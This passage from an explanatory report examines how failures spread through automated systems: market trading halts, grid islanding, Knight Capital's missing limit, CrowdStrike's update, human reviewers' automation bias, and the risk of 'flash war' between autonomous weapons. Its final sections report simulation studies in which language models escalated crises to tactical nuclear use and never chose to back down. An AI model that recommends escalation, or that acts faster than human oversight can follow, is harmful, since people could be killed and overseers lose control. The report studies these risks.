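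Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. An army could do the same with its air-defence crews by inserting a false missile track into an exercise. It would tell some crews that a second battery is checking the track and others that they are on their own.

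## Which pauses, partitions and limits stop a failure from spreading?

Backups and voting reduce the number of errors that reach an effector, but voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share, so designers also need ways to contain the errors that get through. They can pause activity, divide the network, limit what each effector may do, release changes gradually, or require a person's approval. These measures all loosen the coupling between parts, but any of them can backfire. Most of the evidence comes from stock markets, power grids and ordinary software rather than AI.

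### Pausing a market

In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt steadied futures prices while many shares kept falling. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, US regulators then introduced trial pauses for individual shares in June 2010 and approved their replacement, a system of price bands, on May 31, 2012. Each share has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for the largest companies, and nobody may trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

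A separate rule, dating from 1988, halts the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges advised by trading firms, describes the current version. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

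### August 24, 2015

The hardest test of the price bands came on a Monday morning, when bad news from Asia set off heavy selling. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of what happened.

The New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after the official start that morning, it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. This caused trouble for exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade all day like a company's. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but traders often couldn't sell those shares or tell what they were worth, so some funds fell much further than their holdings.

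The price falls on August 24 set off trading halts under the price bands. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Those products averaged about three halts each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

The halts then hindered the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows, because the bands block fast rises as well as fast falls. After a halt, an exchange holds an auction to match buyers and sellers, but the exchanges limited how far the auction price could move. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that these limits left some auctions with unfilled orders. Those orders could push the price straight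 back to the edge of the band and cause another halt. The ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained that exchanges had no common rule for reopening.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Exchanges halted 90 of them, one 11 times. It also compares funds that own the same S&P 500 shares. Trading in one, run by iShares, stopped twice, and between the two halts the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size. For two rival funds, the gap was about six times as wide as usual. A wide gap means that traders are unsure what something is worth, so the halts may have made pricing harder. But a fund already in trouble was also more likely to reach the price limit that triggers a halt, so the comparison can't show how much of the widening the halts caused.

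The market-wide halt was never triggered. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%, and the shares it owned fell 8% at their lowest, which would have been enough for a halt. But the official index used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The index was the safeguard's sensor, and it was partly out of date because of the same event that made the safeguard necessary.

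The exchanges later widened the limits on reopening prices and began to extend a halt automatically when orders didn't match, according to the NYSE.

### Four halts in ten days

Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 16, the S&P 500 was down 7% one second after the market opened. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices were less volatile once trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

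Even so, CME, a linked futures exchange, stopped trading late because it did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during the delays. The exchanges have an interest in concluding that their system worked, and nobody can rerun those days without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as the index approached the limit, and thinks it would probably have been fine without a pause.

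### Do traders rush to get out first?

The larger worry in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is that a trading halt can cause some of the selling it is meant to stop, which the paper calls the "magnet effect". Investors can't sell during a halt, however bad the news becomes, so owning shares when one begins is risky. As the index nears the limit that triggers the halt, some investors sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the index closer to the limit and gives others a reason to sell.

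The team tested this model on S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This matches the model, though markets tend to become more volatile during large falls anyway.

Market-wide trading halts worked worst in China, which in January 2016 began pausing trading after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. Trading halted on two of the first four days, and the authorities then abandoned the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

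Other studies found no magnet effect. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, reports that trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not traders knew where it was. The WFE, which represents stock exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

These results may differ because the rules and markets differ. Chen thinks China set its limit too close to the market's ordinary movements. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, a fall of 5% or more happens about once in 44 trading days. With a standard deviation of 1%, such a fall would almost never happen. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the comparison shows why one country can't simply copy another's limit. The same applies to any automatic stop, because people will plan around one that ordinary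 conditions often trigger.

### Dividing the network

Islanding splits a power grid into parts that can run alone. An island seldom has exactly as much generation as its customers need, so engineers combine islanding with automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

The relays that shed load work without instructions from a control centre. Each one measures the grid's frequency and disconnects some customers if the frequency falls to a set level. Engineers give the relays different levels. Suppose an island has 1,000 MW of demand and only 850 MW of generation. If relays cut 50 MW at each of several levels, the frequency stops falling after three steps. If they all acted at one level and together cut 300 MW, the island would have 150 MW too much generation, which could damage equipment or make power stations disconnect. Many of the Virginia data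 centres shared a single threshold by accident, so they disconnected together after the third voltage disturbance.

Load shedding helped to save much of Europe's grid on November 4, 2006. A chain of line failures that started in Germany split the grid into three parts and left the western part about 9,000 MW short. Relays there cut off some 15 million households to reduce demand, while the rest kept their power. Operators rejoined the three parts in about 40 minutes. In the North American blackout of 2003, one isolated section of the grid, mostly in western New York, kept supplying about 5,700 MW because its hydroelectric stations roughly matched its demand. Other isolated sections had too little generation and lost power. Partitions also work only against some kinds of failure. The Iberian plans could not stop a rise in voltage in 2025.

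The main drawback of separation is that an isolated part loses help from its neighbours. Suppose ten areas each need 100 units of power and can generate 110. If one area loses a power station that produces 30, the ten together can still generate 1,070 units, more than the 1,000 they need. On its own, the damaged area could generate only 80 and would have to cut off a fifth of its demand. Grids therefore stay connected in normal times and split only in an emergency, so they need a way to recognise the emergency in time.

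A robotaxi company faces the same choice when it decides whether each district should have its own remote staff. Suppose the invented fleet of 500 cars, whose staff could answer 15 requests a minute, serves a city of five equal districts. Each car normally has a 1% chance of sending a request in any minute, but then one district loses power.

| Chance of a request per minute in the dark district | One shared team | Separate team for each district |
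|---|---|---|
| 6% | No queue | About 50 cars waiting, all in the dark district |
| 20% | About 44 cars waiting in the dark district and 15 elsewhere | About 85 cars waiting, almost all in the dark district |

In the larger emergency, separate teams protect the other districts, but more cars get stuck in total. In the smaller emergency, a shared team copes easily, but a separate team does not. A company could start with a shared team and split it only when the queue begins to grow, much as a grid does.

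If the cars in each of five districts ran a different software version, a bad update to one version would stop only a fifth of the fleet. But if all five versions came from the same model and training data, they would still share blind spots.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept trading after filling customers' orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. The program followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

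Knight was adding new code to the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the part of the function that counted how many shares it had already traded, and nobody had retested it since. Knight intended to delete the old function and reused its on/off setting for the new code. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, the old function started sending orders to the market with no working share count to stop it.

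Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left the firm holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

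Knight did have a limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. It relied on a person watching a screen that didn't show the limit and that lagged when trading was heavy. The two unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million.

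At the average rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would therefore have acted within about a second, faster than any person could have, even with a perfect screen.

The position of a limit matters as well as its size. Knight Capital checked orders before they reached the faulty program but did too little checking afterwards. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have revealed the fault. In an air-defence network, a limit should therefore sit on the launcher itself, where it still works if the radar, the classifier and the command post are all wrong. The limit might allow two missiles before a person has to reset it, or forbid firing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft.

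Knight's case is evidence of what can happen without a working limit, which is weaker than evidence that limits work. Limits can also do harm, since a launcher allowed to fire only two missiles can't intercept a third real incoming missile. A limit on each effector also does little about a common-cause failure in a large fleet, because a thousand drones with one shot each can still fire a thousand shots. Limiting the total requires the drones to communicate or to get permission from a central point, which they could then all lose at the same time.

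The law had required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind since July 2011. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but the SEC found that Knight had fixed only that problem.

### Releasing changes in stages

Knight installed its new code over several days, a few servers at a time. Staged release is normally a safeguard, because a bad change reaches only a few machines before somebody notices. At Knight it didn't reveal the missed server, because the orders that activated the old function didn't arrive until the new service began.

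On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software without rolling it out in stages. Falcon runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and the update crashed Windows machines around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations such as hospitals and airlines, so the disruption was far greater than the percentage suggests.

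According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained a rule that looked at 21 pieces of information, but the software on each machine supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing piece, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software had never needed to read it. Testing did not catch the mismatch, and a program that checked new rules also assumed there would be 21 pieces.

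Falcon includes machine-learning models, but this update was a set of ordinary matching rules. CrowdStrike released new versions of the main software, including those models, in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released rule updates faster because they had to keep up with new attacks. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed needed repair, and the number online took about ten days to return to roughly normal.

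CrowdStrike now sends each rule update first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting at each stage. The fault that crashed 8.5 million machines would have shown up almost at once, so if the first group had contained a thousandth of those machines, only about 8,500 would have crashed.

Staging works much less well for rare faults. Suppose a flaw makes one machine in 100,000 fail each day. A test group of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of revealing it in a day, while a fleet of 8.5 million would average 85 failures a day. Waymo's construction-zone flaw was similarly slow to appear. A small test group may also fail to reveal a feedback loop between machines. For example, ten trading agents might behave well in a market that ten thousand would disrupt.

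The wait also leaves machines that haven't received a security update open to attack. An operator can reduce this risk by making the first stages very short and letting customers with critical equipment go last.

### A person as a delay and a check

Requiring a person to approve an action adds a delay, which gives other information time to arrive. It also adds a check, but only if the person can judge the matter without relying on the machine's answer. The Patriot crews of 2003 added little delay and little check, since they had seconds to decide and mostly saw what the computer had concluded.

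Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

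People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how many mistakes it caused.

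In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up that did count mistakes, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
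|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets also changed their answers about twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

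It is doubtful that the last row of the table shows both groups often rejecting good advice, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the analysis seems to include trials in which the two already agreed. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 trials in total, whether or not the AI disagreed, and the analysis includes 1,592. Someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

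The difference between the cadets and the public is more believable, but its cause is uncertain. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is little better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for this gap in skill. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

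Real operators may rely on the machine more than these participants did. Everyone in the experiments answered before seeing the advice, whereas a missile crew often sees the computer's label first. Asking operators to record their own judgement before the label appears might make them more independent, if there is time. Making the AI more accurate could make them less independent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

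### When every alarm sounds at once

Human reviewers also have limited capacity. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check an alarm, and one arrives every ten minutes on average. The reviewer is busy about 3% of the time and can examine each alarm properly. If a common cause, such as radar interference, then produces 30 alarms at once, checking them all takes ten minutes. If each needs a decision within one minute, the reviewer can check only three of them in time.

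What happens to the other 27 alarms depends on what the system does when nobody answers. If it fires, it does so without human approval at the moment when errors are most likely. If it holds fire, any real missiles among the 27 get through. The reviewer could instead spend two seconds on each alarm, but that is barely enough time to read the label and press a button.

Ten reviewers could check all 30 within the minute. On a normal day, though, each would be busy about 0.3% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert. They would also learn from false alarms that alarms rarely matter. Staff at Knight generally ignored the kind of email that could have warned them.

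Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent by how serious its actions are, whether they can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has. Under this approach, an agent could rearrange a calendar without asking, but a money transfer would need a stronger check. The paper also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people it is supposed to help. Every missile launch is serious and irreversible, so ranking actions this way wouldn't much reduce the number of alarms a launcher's reviewer has to check. Grouping alarms that share a source would help more, because the reviewer would see one problem instead of 30. But a program would probably have to do the grouping, and if it grouped a real missile with false alarms, the reviewer might dismiss them all.

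### Which design suits which failure?

Diversity is meant to make parts less likely to share a flaw. None of these designs does that. In the table, entries marked "field" rest at least partly on real events, and the others rest on reasoning or simulation.

| Design | Cascade | Common-cause failure | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Works poorly if linked parts don't stop and restart together (field: August 2015) | Gives people time to find the flaw, but the parts still share it when they restart | Interrupts the loop (field: the 2010 futures halt), though people may act early to avoid the pause |
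| Partition | Stops the spread if each part can run alone (field: Europe in 2006, western New York in 2003) | No help if every part has the flaw (field: the British flight-plan computers in 2023) | Breaks the loop if the cut runs across it |
| Limit on each effector | Reduces what each failed part can pass on | Limits the damage from each part, but the total grows with their number (field: Knight Capital, which had no working limit) | Limits how far the loop can run (simulation: Kohli's trading cap) |
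| Staged release | Little use once a cascade has begun | Catches flaws that appear quickly (field: CrowdStrike, which skipped the stages) but can miss rare ones | May miss a loop that needs many machines |
| Human approval | Can stop the spread if the person has time and separate information (field: the Patriot battery that held fire) | Weak, because requests arrive together (field: San Francisco in December 2025) | Slows the loop to human speed, if the reviewer can keep up |

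## Could opposing automated forces escalate before people can intervene?

Pauses, partitions and limits are easiest to arrange when one owner or regulator controls the whole network, which is not the case when two hostile forces face each other. If each side's sensors monitor the other's weapons and each side's software responds within seconds, the two forces become one feedback loop that neither side designed or can test in advance. Some analysts fear that a small incident could grow into serious fighting before anyone can stop it, which they call a "flash war" by analogy with flash crashes in markets.

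*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists flash war among the ways autonomous weapons might fail and cites an April 2016 talk of that name by Scharre. No flash war is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from analogies, wargames and simulations.

### Two booksellers

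In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) traced the price to two fixed multipliers, which need no AI. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed the margin to buy one if a customer ordered it.

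Each full round multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

The recorded prices fit this rule closely. When Eisen's lab first noticed the book, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. Applying the two rules in turn from that price soon gives a bordeebook price of $3,536,674, close to the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds give a price within $50 of the recorded peak.

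On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Under the same rules, prices would have taken about 51 rounds to reach $23.7 million again, which is about seven weeks at one round a day or less than a minute at one round a second.

Neither rule looks dangerous alone, and profnath's lowers the price slightly. The prices grow because the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and each seller sets only one of them.

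Suppose Blue's software launches nine drones for every ten enemy drones it detects, and Red's launches twelve for every ten. Each round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the size of the exchange by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An exchange that starts with ten drones therefore reaches about a hundred after 30 rounds, or five minutes if a round takes ten seconds. Blue's commanders might not expect this, since their software always launches fewer drones than it detects. If Red launched only eleven for every ten, the multiplier would be 0.99 and the exchange would slowly fade.

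Escalation between drone forces is more limited than the book's price spiral, because an army eventually runs out of drones and a price can rise forever. But the price spiral did no damage because nobody bought the book, whereas drones can kill people and give leaders a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped.

### The argument for expecting a flash war

Scharre points out that a weapon, unlike a nuclear power plant, has an enemy trying to make it fail. Rivals are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, so they can't foresee how their systems will interact. Making the software predictable would not solve this, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. The systems also act so quickly that people have little time to correct what goes wrong.

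Scharre contrasts this with a false alarm on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". The case is stronger evidence for the value of human judgement than for how close the world came to war, because it is unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

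Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, develop the argument for swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another:

1. The faster side has an advantage, so each side has a reason to take people out of the decision. Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that a rival more willing to delegate authority to machines might force the United States to reconsider its own restraint.
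2. In a severe crisis, rival swarms may operate close together. A swarm that waits may be destroyed, so its software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second.
3. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction can look like an attack.
4. Rivals can't rehearse such an encounter together, so nobody can work out every outcome beforehand.
5. One side's reaction may therefore set off the other's, and a crisis may become a war, or a war may become more violent.
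6. Cold War crews could double-check an alarm because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Swarms would remove that time.

The second step is the weakest, because Altmann and Sauer also describe small drones as cheap and disposable, and a force that can accept losing its drones can wait before firing. The pressure to fire at once would be greater if the swarm threatened something valuable, such as a ship or a command post. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism would not operate against an enemy without such weapons.

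They cite the book prices and the 2010 flash crash as evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. These cases show that programs from different owners can form a runaway loop, but not whether two armies would choose rules whose multipliers have a product above 1.

Supporters of military AI share some of the concern. The Arms Control Association points out that a US commission that wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 also warned of "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability".

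### A wargame with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame with human players set in a future conflict in East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had AI and autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves in the wargame. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China used submarines against shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets. Yuna Wong, who led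 the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that".

In this account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans had time to puzzle over the blockade, and the allies decided to sink the submarine after judging China's behaviour unacceptable. China also attacked uncrewed targets as if this carried little risk, which provoked an attack on a crewed one. Earlier in the game, Japan and the United States had set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched.

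Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. In a real crisis, that could mean giving up some control when leaders most need it.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. In the wargame, Japan and the United States came closer to this arrangement than China did, but it left China with the initiative. An army that adopts it may therefore feel pressure to abandon it, though a single game can't show how common such pressure is.

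### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments have replaced the human players with language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early one by Rivera and colleagues, in which every model tested showed some initial escalation, although peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones.

Three studies in 2026 tested models in nuclear crises: Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*; Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*; and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

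| Study | Models | Design | Nuclear escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games between two AI leaders, who chose at the same time from 30 options, over 329 turns in all | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games; strategic nuclear attack was rare |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 escalation scenarios with varied countries and wording, each a single choice among five options, asked five times | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers |
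| League and Dawson | Not named | A few runs of a border crisis in three versions, with free-form moves | Nuclear use only in the version that told one side to settle the dispute on its terms |

The rates in the first two rows differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, most of them threats. Their highest rate of actual nuclear use was 1.9%, for Gemini. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, 45% of games would include at least one:

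1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in study design. In a game, each harsh move makes the next situation worse, whereas each of Jensen's scenarios starts fresh.

Payne's results resemble a feedback loop in that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, so tests without time pressure could mislead about how a model behaves in a fast crisis.

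The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of Jensen's escalation prompts. If an army can't predict its own model's advice, it is even less likely to predict the advice its rival gets from another model.

League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives, not the models, cause the escalation. In their first two versions, the AI players set their own goals and found ways out of the crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs can't settle the question, especially since their players could write their own moves while Payne's had to choose from a list. If they are right, an army's instructions to its system would partly determine the risk of escalation, and an order such as "win before the deadline" could be dangerous with any model.

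### Reasons for doubt

In the nearest historical parallel, an American F-16 and a Patriot radar each treated the other as a threat in 2003, and the exchange ended after one shot. This offers limited reassurance, because in past crises people made many of the decisions that armies may soon delegate to automated systems.

Political leaders also control the most dangerous steps. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A flash war would therefore probably begin as a short burst of fighting between drones, ships or missile batteries. It could still kill soldiers and leave leaders little time to decide what to do next, as in RAND's game.

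The models in the simulations did not command weapons, and they wrote out their reasoning each turn. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend than of what drone software would do in half a second.

Automation could also slow a crisis. Altmann and Sauer mention the argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Losing a drone also gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. But attacking drones may be more tempting because no crew would be lost. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says it is unclear how uncrewed weapons affect leaders' readiness to use force.

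Better sensors and classifiers would prevent some of the false alarms that could start a loop. They would help less once both sides were shooting, because a correctly identified attack can also trigger a response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the relationship between AI and stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of these systems.

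### No referee

A stock exchange can halt trading because orders pass through its system and traders must accept its rules. In war, Scharre writes, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". The side that stops firing first may lose, so each wants proof that the other has stopped. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that if combat moves too fast for humans to control, wars could also become harder to end (CNAS, 2021).

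One side can still break a loop by itself. In the drone example, Red launches twelve drones for every ten it sees, so the exchange shrinks if Blue launches eight or fewer for every ten. The book prices collapsed in the same way, when profnath cut its price and bordeebook followed. Restraint is much riskier in battle, because Blue would be outnumbered in every round.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop wargame about uncrewed craft in the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2024). The resulting report urged the United States to lead on rules for avoiding collisions with Chinese systems. CNAS (2024) argued that rules among like-minded states can create "islands" of agreement that influence other states.

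Hotlines let leaders explain an accident, but this helps only if the other side has time to listen and a reason to believe them. Scharre points out that the Soviet Union could have called the Pentagon in 1983 to ask about the missiles. The Americans would have denied launching them whether or not they had, so the answer would have been almost worthless. Payne built a similar problem into the simulation. A random accident occasionally replaced a player's move with a harsher one, and the opponent saw only the result. A call would be more convincing if the caller also did something visible, such as turning back the remaining drones.

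Geographic limits give people more time to intervene. If two forces stay 50 km apart, a drone flying at 50 metres a second needs nearly 17 minutes to cross the gap, which is enough for a telephone call, but a missile flying at a kilometre a second needs 50 seconds. Distance is also easier to check than software. Radar can often detect whether a drone has crossed a line, while Altmann and Sauer warn that a state could change a weapon's software back minutes after an inspection.

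Agreed pauses are hard to enforce. Two states could promise to require human approval for ten minutes after any exchange of fire between their uncrewed systems, but neither could see whether the other had changed its settings. A side that expected a pause might also fire everything it had beforehand, much as some traders may sell early to avoid a market halt.

Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to restrict encounters between swarms and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They thought no state that had such weapons would accept it, because it would have to give up too much military capability. They preferred a treaty banning weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people, but a full ban would take away even more capability, so their objection applies to it too. Each weapon would carry a secure recorder of its sensor data and the commands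 it received, which inspectors could use to check compliance. They would read the records only after a suspected violation, so the recorders might deter cheating but could not stop an exchange already under way.
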